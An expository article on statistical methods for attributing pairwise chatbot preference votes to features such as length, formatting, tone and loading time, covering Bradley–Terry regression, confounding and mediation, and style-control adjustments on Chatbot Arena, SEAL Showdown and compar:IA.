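# Statistical methods for attributing pairwise preference votes to response features

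## What a vote records, and what it means to attribute it to a feature

A pairwise vote is a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction the person typed). Public websites collect hundreds of thousands of these votes by letting visitors put a question to two chatbots at once, read both answers and pick one. The sites' operators use the votes to rank chatbots. AI developers use votes of the same kind to train reward models, which give answers numerical scores in place of a human judge. For both purposes, it matters why people chose an answer. One voter may pick an answer because it is correct and another because it is long or friendly, but the two votes look identical in the data.

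A response feature is any property of an answer that someone can measure or label, such as its word count, its use of bold text, or whether it refuses the request. Attributing votes to features means working out which of these properties account for the choices. Some researchers count simple features by program and regress the votes on them. Others have a language model label subtler properties, such as tone, or search for properties that nobody listed beforehand, and then run much the same regression. Researchers can also run experiments in which they rewrite an answer to change one attribute and check whether the judgement changes. All of these methods face the problem that features occur together in real answers, so a feature can appear often in winning answers without having influenced any votes.

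### One prompt, two answers, one vote

A single record contains the prompt, the two answers, the names of the chatbots that wrote them and the choice. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that their site asks for a choice instead of a grade because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard, and visitors don't need one to compare two answers. The site hides the chatbots' names until the visitor has voted. Such blind comparison reduces biases from brands and expectations, according to *compar:IA* (2026), which introduces a similar site run by the French government.

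Visitors can usually also declare a tie, and analysts often discard the ties. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) discarded the ties from the French site and kept 137,293 decisive votes.

A vote carries information about the gap between two answers but, unlike a grade, none about how good either of them was. As Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, two people can make exactly the same choices even if one likes everything on offer and the other dislikes all of it.

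### From votes to scores

The standard summary of such votes is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. The derivation is short, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set it out as follows. Give each chatbot a positive number $\gamma$, its strength, and suppose that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B}.$$

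B then wins with probability $\gamma_B/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. The odds on A are the one probability divided by the other, which comes to $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$. Take logarithms, write $s$ for the logarithm of a strength, and the ratio becomes a difference:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)}=s_A-s_B.$$

In this model, the log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's score. The probability that A beats B is therefore $1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73.1% and a lead of 2 gives 88.1%.

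This is a logistic regression, the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Each chatbot has its own column, which holds +1 if that chatbot wrote answer A, −1 if it wrote answer B, and 0 otherwise. With the scores as weights, the weighted sum of the columns is $s_A-s_B$, and fitting the regression means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and analysts must fix the scale, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. Leaderboards then rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings. In Zilinskas and colleagues' version, a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this kind of rescaling "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

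Describing each chatbot with a single number is a strong simplification. Zilinskas and colleagues ranked 116 chatbots, so the model has to reproduce the win rates of 6,670 possible pairs from 115 free parameters. It cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in the rock–paper–scissors example that Fang and colleagues give.

### Adding the features

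Nothing so far refers to the text of an answer. To bring the text in, analysts add feature differences to the regression. A feature difference is the value of a feature in answer A minus its value in answer B, so if A has 400 words and B has 250, the length difference is 150. Cattelan reports that Springall proposed in 1973 to build the scores entirely out of features. She also gives the version that studies of chatbot votes now use, which keeps a free score for each contestant and puts the features on top:

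$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)}=s_A-s_B+\sum_f \beta_f\,(x_{f,A}-x_{f,B}).$$

Here $x_{f,A}$ is the value of feature $f$ in answer A, and $\beta_f$ is the coefficient for that feature. The scores $s$ now serve as model-identity controls. Each score absorbs a chatbot's average strength, including the effect of any style it uses consistently across its answers. If each chatbot used the same amount of bold text in all its answers, the scores could absorb the effect of bold completely, and we could not estimate its coefficient from the votes. The estimate therefore depends on variation among answers from the same chatbot.

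A coefficient is in units of log-odds, and $e^{\beta}$ is the factor by which the odds change. Zilinskas and colleagues find that greater use of bold text is associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning when the regression includes only formatting features and the chatbots' scores, and 11.0% higher odds when it also includes measures of length and language. The corresponding changes in win rate are smaller. An even contest has odds of 1 to 1. Raising them by 11% makes them 1.11 to 1, which is a win rate of 1.11/2.11, or 52.6%. Raising them by 19% gives a win rate of 1.19/2.19, or 54.3%. The same factor adds fewer percentage points in a lopsided contest, because an answer that already wins 80% of the time has little room to gain.

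| Change in the odds | Coefficient | An even contest becomes | An 80% favourite becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% higher | 0.104 | 52.6% | 81.6% |
| 19% higher | 0.174 | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| 2.72 times as high | 1 | 73.1% | 91.6% |

Zilinskas and colleagues standardise each feature difference (express it in standard deviations) so that features with different units can share a table. The 11% therefore refers to a difference of one standard deviation in bold text between the two answers, not to one extra bold phrase. The size of that standard deviation depends on the chatbots on the site, so the same 11% on two sites may refer to quite different amounts of bold text.

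### What pairing removes

The subtraction at the heart of the model is also its main protection against error. Suppose that a voter's private score for answer A is the sum of what A merits, a term for the prompt and a term for the voter:

$$\text{score of } A = q_A + h_{\text{prompt}} + g_{\text{voter}}.$$

Answer B gets the same $h$ and $g$. A hard prompt may lower both answers' scores by 2 and a generous voter may raise both by 3, but the difference is still $q_A-q_B$. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that any property of the prompt that acts additively cancels in this way. Cattelan makes a similar point about voters, noting that a voter's age cannot enter the model as a variable of its own because it is the same for both answers. Zilinskas and colleagues likewise observe that topic alone cannot predict which answer wins. These effects would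 not cancel in grades. If harsh graders happened to ask the questions that draw long answers, long answers would get low grades for a reason unrelated to length.

The term cancels only if it is the same for both answers, and often it is not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that the prompt's influence is rarely additive. Their example is conciseness, where the best level is higher for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. The task then changes the difference between two answers' scores, so it does not cancel. Voter characteristics can also fail to cancel. Cattelan analyses the choices of 303 students in Vienna between pairs of foreign universities. Students who knew Spanish well leaned towards Barcelona, so knowing Spanish raised only one side's score. Averaging over voters who differ in this way can hide an effect. If technical jargon adds 1 to the log-odds for half the voters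 and subtracts 1 for the other half, the pooled win rate for the answer with jargon is exactly 50% and the pooled coefficient is zero, though jargon matters to every voter.

The problem is worse when voters write their own prompts, as they do on these sites. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. The voters who see jargon are then mostly those who like it, so the votes overstate how much it would appeal to anyone else. Comparing two answers to the same prompt doesn't remove this bias, because the voter's expertise affects how much they prefer one answer to the other.

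Pairing also doesn't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Longer answers, for example, tend to contain more bold text and more lists. If A is both longer and more heavily formatted than B, the subtraction leaves both differences in place, and the single vote for A is equally consistent with either having mattered.

### Three questions about one feature

Suppose that longer answers win more often. A person might then ask three questions about length. The first is whether length predicts the vote, meaning that a guess based on length alone is right more often than a coin toss. The second is whether length still predicts the vote among pairs that are alike in their other measured features. The link that remains is called the adjusted association. The third is whether making an answer longer would win it votes, which is a causal question.

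People often confuse these questions, partly because they can quote the same regression coefficient in answer to all of them. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) separates description and prediction from counterfactual prediction, which concerns how things would be "if the world had been different". Whether length predicts the vote, with or without adjustment, is a question about the votes people cast. Whether lengthening an answer would help is a counterfactual question because it concerns votes that nobody cast, and adding more controls to a regression does not by itself turn a predictive analysis into a counterfactual one. Zilinskas and colleagues state that their coefficients are not the effects of adding a feature to an otherwise unchanged answer.

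A predictive model is enough for someone who only wants to forecast winners. A developer deciding whether to make a chatbot wordier needs a causal estimate, and so does a site that wants to remove the effect of formatting from its ranking.

### The causal effect of a feature

Statisticians define causal effects with potential outcomes. Fix a voter, a prompt and answer B. Let $V(1)$ be 1 if A would win with the feature and 0 if it would lose, and let $V(0)$ be the result for the same answer A without the feature. The causal effect of the feature is the average of the difference over voters, prompts and answers:

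$$\text{effect}=\mathbb{E}\,[V(1)-V(0)].$$

The voter sees one version of A and votes once, so one of the two values is always missing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this the fundamental challenge. Answers that have the feature also differ in other ways from answers that lack it, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the feature's effect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of measuring how a reward model responds to sentiment on data in which the very negative texts also have more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference in average reward then combines the effects of all three, and it could be large even if sentiment had no effect on the reward.

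"The same answer without the feature" needs careful definition. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, think of the change as an instruction to the writer, such as to word a complaint politely, which is at least something a person could do. But an instruction can leave a lot open. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers both mothers who go on for three months and mothers who soon stop, though the result for the infant may differ. "Make the answer longer" also leaves open how to do it. A writer can repeat a point, add an example or add caveats, and there is no reason to expect voters to treat these alike.

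A related choice is whether to include the effects of other properties that vary with the feature. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the isolated effect of one attribute from its natural effect, which includes the effects of other parts of the text that vary with it. For length, the isolated effect is the effect of adding words while keeping everything else about the answer the same. The natural effect also includes the effect of the facts and examples that usually come with extra words. Both are legitimate targets, but they can differ, so a claim that "length wins votes" is incomplete until its author specifies which effect is meant.

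### Length and detail: an invented dataset

An invented dataset of 10,000 pairs can illustrate these ideas because the causes of its votes are known. In every pair, one answer is more detailed than the other, and the more detailed answer wins with log-odds 1, or 73.1% of the time. Length has no effect, so padding an answer with empty words would not change its chance of winning. But detail takes space, and in 90% of the pairs the more detailed answer is also longer.

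An analyst who looks only at length will find that it predicts the vote rather well. The longer answer is the more detailed one in 9,000 pairs and wins 73.1% of those. In the other 1,000 pairs it is the less detailed one and wins 26.9%. Altogether it wins

$$0.9\times 73.1\%+0.1\times 26.9\%=68.5\%.$$

A regression with length as its only feature would give a coefficient of 0.78, so being the longer answer would seem to multiply the odds of winning the vote by 2.17.

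Now hold detail fixed. The more detailed answer wins at the same rate whether it is the longer or the shorter of the two, and so does the less detailed one:

| | Win rate when longer | Win rate when shorter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed answer | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0 |
| Less detailed answer | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0 |
| All answers together | 68.5% | 31.5% | 37 points |

A regression that contains both feature differences correctly gives detail a coefficient of 1 and length a coefficient of 0. Detail is a confounder here because it influences both the length of an answer and the vote, which makes the two correlated even though length has no effect on the vote. The calculation in the table follows Pryzant and colleagues' method for a measured confounder: group the data by the confounder, take the difference within each group, and average the differences. It works here because the dataset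 records detail exactly and has no other confounder. If the labels for detail were noisy, part of the 37-point gap would remain.

Length plays a different role when the question is about the effect of detail. Adding detail makes an answer longer, so length comes after detail in the causal order. A variable that the feature changes and that in turn changes the vote is a mediator, and the effect that passes through it is part of the feature's effect. Length isn't a mediator in this dataset, because voters ignore it. But suppose voters disliked long answers, with a coefficient of −0.4 on length, and a writer could not add detail without adding length. If two answers were otherwise equal, adding detail to one would raise its log-odds of winning by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, giving it 64.6% of the votes. In the regression with both features, the coefficient on detail would still be 1, because the regression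 holds length fixed. A developer who read that coefficient as the benefit of more detailed answers would expect 73.1%.

So the same regression table can give the full effect of length but only part of the effect of detail. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for interpreting all such coefficients in the same way. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces the term to a 2013 article by Westreich and Greenland. A variant arises when several features partly measure the same thing. For example, bold text, headings and lists might all be signs of a well-organised answer. If a reader takes each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to that feature, their shared element, organisation, will seem to have no effect because it has no coefficient of its own. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes the same mistake in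 research on social class and health.

Separating length from detail also depends on the 1,000 pairs in which the more detailed answer is the shorter one. This requirement is called overlap, and it means the data must contain answers with and without the feature that are otherwise alike. If the more detailed answer were always the longer one, the two feature differences would be the same column of numbers. Coefficients of 1 and 0 would fit the votes as well as 0 and 1, or a half each, and collecting more votes would not help distinguish them. Estimates become imprecise well before the features align perfectly. With 1,000 votes and the two features aligned in 90% of pairs, the 95% interval for the effect of length on the odds runs from about 21% lower to 26% higher. With alignment in 99% of pairs, it runs from about half the odds to double.

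Features of real answers can be strongly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers are rarely both complete and succinct, and they tested how correlation between features affects reward models. They took answers scored for truthfulness and instruction following, which have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset. They generated artificial votes from a fixed weighting of the two scores and varied the correlation between them in the training data. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs with the same correlation, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs with a negative correlation. A model can thus predict votes fairly well on data like its training data while having learned little about how much each feature contributes to them.

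Controlling for more of the text is not a safe way to handle unmeasured confounders, because the full text of both answers determines whether the feature is present. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, point out that answers with identical text never differ in the feature, so adjusting for the entire text makes overlap fail completely. They propose training a language model to compress the text, keeping what bears on the outcome and discarding what only reveals the feature. The feature must still vary among answers that are alike in what remains.

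## Chatbot Arena: adjusting a leaderboard for length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with far larger models on Chatbot Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, suspected that presentation was part of the reason. In August it published a correction called style control, which adds feature differences to the Bradley–Terry regression. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang explain the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS took the idea from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that adjusts for length, and Zilinskas and colleagues later applied LMSYS's version to the French votes.

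### The regression

LMSYS counts four features in each answer. One is length in tokens, the word fragments in which chatbots read and write. The others are the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression has the form already given, with a score $s$ for each chatbot and a coefficient $\beta$ for each of the four features. LMSYS calls the scores the model coefficients and the $\beta$s the style coefficients, and estimates them all together from the same votes. But its feature difference $z_f$ is not a plain subtraction. LMSYS divides the difference by the sum of the two values,

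$$z_f=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{x_{f,A}-x_{f,B}}{x_{f,A}+x_{f,B}}\right),$$

and normalises the result so that coefficients for different features are comparable.

The formula divides the difference in length by the combined length because 20 extra tokens matter more between short answers than between long ones. LMSYS compares a pair of answers with 500 and 520 tokens, which a reader would call equally long, with a pair of 20 and 40 tokens, which differ a great deal. Before normalising, the formula gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, for the first pair and 20/60, or 0.33, for the second. Only the ratio of the lengths matters, so answers of 500 and 1,000 tokens also give 0.33.

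The same formula is cruder for formatting, because many answers have none. It gives 1, the largest possible value, whether one answer has one header or ten, as long as the other has none.

### Coefficients and ranks

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different features in it each time:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
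| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all four features, length has by far the largest coefficient. Between evenly matched chatbots, an answer that is one normalised unit longer wins 56.2% of the time, compared with only 50.8% for an answer with one more unit of lists. Leaving length out makes the list coefficient 3.6 times as large, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then partly reflects length. Adding the formatting features to a regression on length alone lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249.

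The ranks below are from the overall leaderboard. Several chatbots can share a rank, and five of them shared sixth place before the adjustment.

| | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

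The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell a long way, and the Claude models rose. LMSYS also writes that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but this is hard to see in its figures. With both adjustments, Llama stayed sixth overall and gained only in the sense that the two small models no longer ranked beside it. On the harder prompts, which LMSYS ranks separately, Llama rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to share first place. The overall leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout.

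The formatting adjustment moved Claude 3 Opus much further than the length adjustment did, even though length has the larger coefficient. This can happen because an adjustment changes a chatbot's score by roughly the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the chatbot's usual style and its opponents'. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, a length coefficient of 0.249 adds about 43 points to the score of a chatbot whose answers are consistently one unit longer than its opponents'. It adds nothing for a chatbot whose answers are of average length. If a chatbot hardly formats its answers, a small formatting coefficient can therefore change its score more than the larger length coefficient does.

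### Why each chatbot needs its own coefficient

Suppose a strong chatbot beats a weak one 75% of the time, regardless of answer length, and writes the longer answer in 80% of their contests. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of the time. A regression on length alone would give length a coefficient of 0.62, even though length had no effect on the votes. Including a score for each chatbot in the regression reduces the length coefficient to zero.

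Liu (2026) found something similar in real Arena votes without using these scores. Liu regressed about 98,000 votes on 11 text features, including word count, formatting and measures of flattery and hedging. Because better chatbots might simply write more, Liu also looked separately at contests between chatbots whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In those contests the word-count coefficient was 0.14, down from 0.58. Much of the apparent preference for long answers had come from strong chatbots with long answers beating weak chatbots with short ones.

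Matching on win rates controls for chatbot quality less precisely than giving each chatbot a coefficient, but the drop is large enough to show that quality matters. In the close contests, ranking answers by the 11 features put a random winning answer above a random losing one 58.5% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The features help a little with prediction, but too little to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when chatbots are evenly matched. Some of that help may also come from differences in quality between individual answers, which neither Liu's matching nor a score for each chatbot can remove.

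### One regression, two purposes

Leaderboard operators estimate the style coefficients only to remove the effect of style from the chatbots' scores. It matters little to them how the correction is divided among features, as long as the total is right. Researchers studying voters are interested in the coefficients themselves rather than the chatbots' ranking.

When LMSYS added length to its formatting-only regression, the coefficient for lists fell by 72%, from 0.111 to 0.031. A researcher who wanted to know whether people like lists would have drawn quite different conclusions from the two regressions. Yet GPT-4o-mini was eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth on the leaderboard with either one.

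The purposes also call for different choices of feature. To rank chatbots, an operator must decide which ways of winning votes should not count, and LMSYS concedes that what qualifies as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. For example, headers in a long set of instructions may help the reader find a step, so subtracting their effect takes away credit that the chatbot arguably earned. Someone studying voters doesn't have to decide whether the preference for headers is a good one, but they do have to consider every property that tends to accompany headers, since any of these could be what the voters liked.

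### Is the adjusted score closer to ability?

LMSYS expects the adjusted scores to better reflect a chatbot's "intrinsic ability". They would if length and formatting swayed voters without making answers better, and if the regression measured this effect correctly. The votes alone cannot establish either condition.

LMSYS calls length a confounder, but in a comparison of chatbots it acts more like a mediator. The chatbot determines how long its answers are, and their length may then affect the vote. Subtracting the effect of length therefore removes one of the ways a chatbot can win votes. To estimate the chatbot's remaining effect, we need to estimate the causal effect of length on votes, and an unmeasured confounder would bias that estimate.

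LMSYS notes in its caveats that writing out reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better. Like detail in the invented dataset, such reasoning could give length a positive coefficient even if voters ignored length. If that coefficient were 0.249, a chatbot that wrote one unit more than its opponents, all of it useful reasoning, would lose about 43 points. If chatbots ramble when they don't know the answer, the coefficient will instead be too low, and the wordiest chatbots will keep credit for some votes that they won by length.

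Because each chatbot has its own score, the length coefficient comes from occasions when a chatbot wrote more or less than it usually does against a given opponent. LMSYS then uses it to correct for permanent differences in length between chatbots, but voters may not treat these two kinds of variation alike, which is also a problem for the adjustment. A chatbot may write an unusually long answer because the question needed one, whereas a chatbot that is always long-winded writes at length whether or not the question needs it.

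If the regression has the right form, the adjusted score estimates how a chatbot would do in votes between answers with the same numbers of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. This is useful because developers can gain places on the leaderboard by making their chatbots wordier. Showing that the score measures ability requires evidence from outside the votes, such as scores on tests with right and wrong answers.

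### Adding emoji and tone

In April 2025 the site's team extended the method to emoji and tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), counted the emoji in each answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label its tone as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. They instructed Gemini to choose one label for the whole conversation and to judge only the chatbot's manner, ignoring the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was.

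| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length again has by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient for emoji is close to zero, so any advantage exuberant answers have doesn't seem to come from the emoji themselves. The coefficient for a very positive tone is about 50% larger when the model leaves out length and formatting, which suggests that enthusiastic answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. Adjusting for all the features moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 up. The adjusted score therefore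 depends on which features the analyst includes.

Chen and colleagues also give plain win rates for each pair of tones, which make the effect of tone look much larger. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures also reflect differences between the chatbots. Chen and colleagues note that newer chatbots seem more expressive than older ones, and if the newer ones are also better, they would win many of these contests in any tone. Very negative answers went against the trend, beating negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects users who ask a chatbot to mock them and prefer the answer that does so properly. If so, the same tone can win or lose votes depending on the request, and a single coefficient averages over both cases.

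A coefficient for tone could also include an effect of correctness. LMArena's copy of *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* prints a sample answer for each tone. The "negative" sample answers a riddle about a girl named Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. It tells the user that one detail of the question was unnecessary, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected that answer may have disliked the tone, but they probably noticed the mistake. A single example can't show how often this happens.

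### Arena in late 2026

All of these rankings are now out of date. The site has been renamed twice, to LMArena and then Arena, and the October 2026 entries in its *Leaderboard Changelog* add chatbots such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Large 4. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a separate voting site that uses the same correction, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment. Its archive has no style-controlled versions for coding, images or video, and no separate leaderboards adjusted for sentiment.

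Search is an exception to the default of style control. In August 2025, Arena went back to showing ordinary Bradley–Terry scores for search because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, and it has not logged a return to style control since. This is a good reason to be cautious about using one set of coefficients everywhere.

The coefficients seem steadier across time. LMArena (2025) described them as fairly stable when it released 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year. *RSI Arena* estimated the length coefficient at two stages of its own voting and got 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559). Both intervals include LMSYS's older figure of 0.249, but they are too wide to confirm it very precisely.

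Arena has also begun to adjust for influences unrelated to how an answer is written. In March 2026 it started turning a tenth of its ordinary one-chatbot conversations into contests. The votes revealed two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and chatbots had an advantage if the same company had made the chatbot that wrote the earlier turns. In May Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. The second bias fits LMArena's finding a year earlier that Gemini models did better late in a conversation if the previous answer had come from another Gemini model.

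Arena does not seem to have run the experiments that would settle the causal question, so its adjustment still appears to rest on observational data. In a 2024 post, LMSYS said that it was looking forward to "prospective randomized trials" of length, Markdown (the formatting code behind headers, bold and lists) and other features. The post remains on Arena's site as *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and still includes that plan. But Arena's *How It Works* lists the style and sentiment analyses among the company's research and no such trial, and the changelog up to 26 October 2026 doesn't mention one either. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that the log has covered every change to the ranking method since July 2025, so if a trial had changed the coefficients since then, the log should include it.

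### SEAL Showdown and the effect of waiting

In September 2025 the data company Scale AI launched a rival leaderboard that collects votes differently. Its users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a second answer from another model. It hides the models' names until the user has chosen an answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a regression with a term for the model the user was already talking to, since familiarity or the earlier conversation might help that model. Scale AI then adds the differences between the two answers in tokens, formatting elements and loading time.

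Scale AI describes the length feature as the difference in tokens, with no division by the sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same between short answers as between long ones. In its raw data, the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The ranks moved accordingly:

| | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
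|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The case for adjusting is probably clearest for OpenAI's o3. Its API often returned text without Markdown, and Scale AI displayed that text unchanged. Adjusting for formatting raised o3 from ninth place to fifth, which seems fair if a technical setting caused the plain text. With all three adjustments, however, o3 ranked ninth again.

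Unlike the features discussed so far, loading time isn't a property of the text. Two identical answers can load at different speeds, so labelling or rewriting the text can't reveal the difference. Scale AI found that longer loading times were associated with more votes. It suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that unobserved confounders could also explain the result.

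"Thinking" modes may distort the adjustment for loading time. A chatbot in this mode works through a problem before it answers, which takes time. In Scale AI's comparisons of Claude models with and without this mode, thinking helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on easier ones. If chatbots also think longest about difficult prompts, their best wins will come after long waits even if nobody likes waiting, and the adjustment would penalise them for the benefits of thinking. Longer answers also take longer to load, so the effects of length and loading time overlap. That may be why Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell to seventh when Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, but only to third when it adjusted for everything.

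To separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the answer itself, researchers need the same text to arrive at different speeds. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) comes close to this with a site that sometimes replays a stored answer instead of generating a new one. For a given chatbot and prompt, whether a visitor gets a stored or new answer looks nearly random. The stored answers were only 1.3% longer in characters than the new ones, though they contained 4.7% more reasoning text. The main analysis has 1,005 decisive votes, which gives even a simple win rate a margin of error of about three percentage points. This design can therefore detect a strong effect of waiting but would easily miss a small one.

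## Compar:IA: how estimates change with the other features included

LMSYS found that lists looked much less important once the regression included length. On 30 September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues published a study of compar:IA, the French government's site, that explored this kind of dependence more fully. They estimated how strongly bold text, headers and lists were associated with winning, first one feature at a time and then with more and more other features included.

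The site opened in October 2024. *compar:IA* reports that visitors choose to take part, that schools and universities use the site widely, and that nearly a third of prompts concern science, technology or education. Visitors don't need an account, so the data don't include their ages or occupations. Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations from the July 2026 release to rank the 116 chatbots that had at least 100 contests each.

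Visitors can exchange several messages with both chatbots before they vote, and in 11.2% of these conversations they continued after voting. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore measured only the messages sent before the vote, so that the regression would not relate votes to text the voter had not yet seen. They joined each chatbot's messages into one text and removed any hidden reasoning before measuring it.

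The regression has the same form as LMSYS's, but it computes feature differences by plain subtraction, so its coefficients are not comparable with Arena's. Zilinskas and colleagues used the bootstrap to compute 95% intervals. They refitted the regression 1,000 times, each time on votes drawn at random from the data with repeats allowed, and took the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. Testing many features makes a few false alarms likely, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

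The intervals may still be too narrow. The bootstrap treats every vote as independent, even when one person cast many of them, because the release doesn't identify users. Resampling whole weeks instead of single votes made little difference, but it only partly accounts for repeat voters.

### Bold text, headers and lists

All the estimates below come from regressions that include a score for each chatbot. Each is the change in the odds of winning when a feature differs by one standard deviation.

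| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Bold text has the largest estimate in every column, and its final 95% interval runs from 8.8% to 13.6%. The estimates for headers and lists each fall by about 60% when the other formatting features are added to the regression. The estimate for lists then loses most of the rest and ends at 1.7%, which is not significant, although testing lists alone would have shown a clear preference for them.

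The full regression in the last column also uses fewer votes, 127,092 instead of 137,113. Zilinskas and colleagues could not calculate every language measure for every answer, partly because some answers were too short. To check whether the missing votes explained the fall from 19.0% to 11.0% for bold, they refitted the formatting-only regression on the smaller sample and got 20.4%. The added features therefore account for a drop from 20.4% to 11.0%, slightly more than the simple comparison shows. Zilinskas and colleagues report this common-sample figure only for bold. The estimate for headers falls by just 2.3 points in the last step, and the change of sample could account for a fair part of that.

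The estimates also depend on how extreme feature differences are handled. In the full regression, Zilinskas and colleagues cap these differences at the 1st and 99th percentiles so that a few unusual contests don't dominate the results. When they apply the same cap to a formatting-only regression, the estimate for bold rises from 19.0% to 22.3%. The cap shrinks the standard deviation, which by itself would lower the estimate per standard deviation. The increase therefore suggests that very large differences in bold win fewer votes than a linear relationship would predict.

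### How a regression divides shared credit

These estimates change because the features tend to occur together. Answers with many headers also tend to be long and to have many lists and bold passages. Statisticians call strong correlation between the variables in a regression collinearity. *Revealing Facts and Avoiding Biases*, a review of statistical problems in epidemiology, explains that an adjusted coefficient depends only on the part of a variable that the other variables do not predict. The coefficient for headers therefore comes from answers that have more or fewer headers than their bold text and lists would predict.

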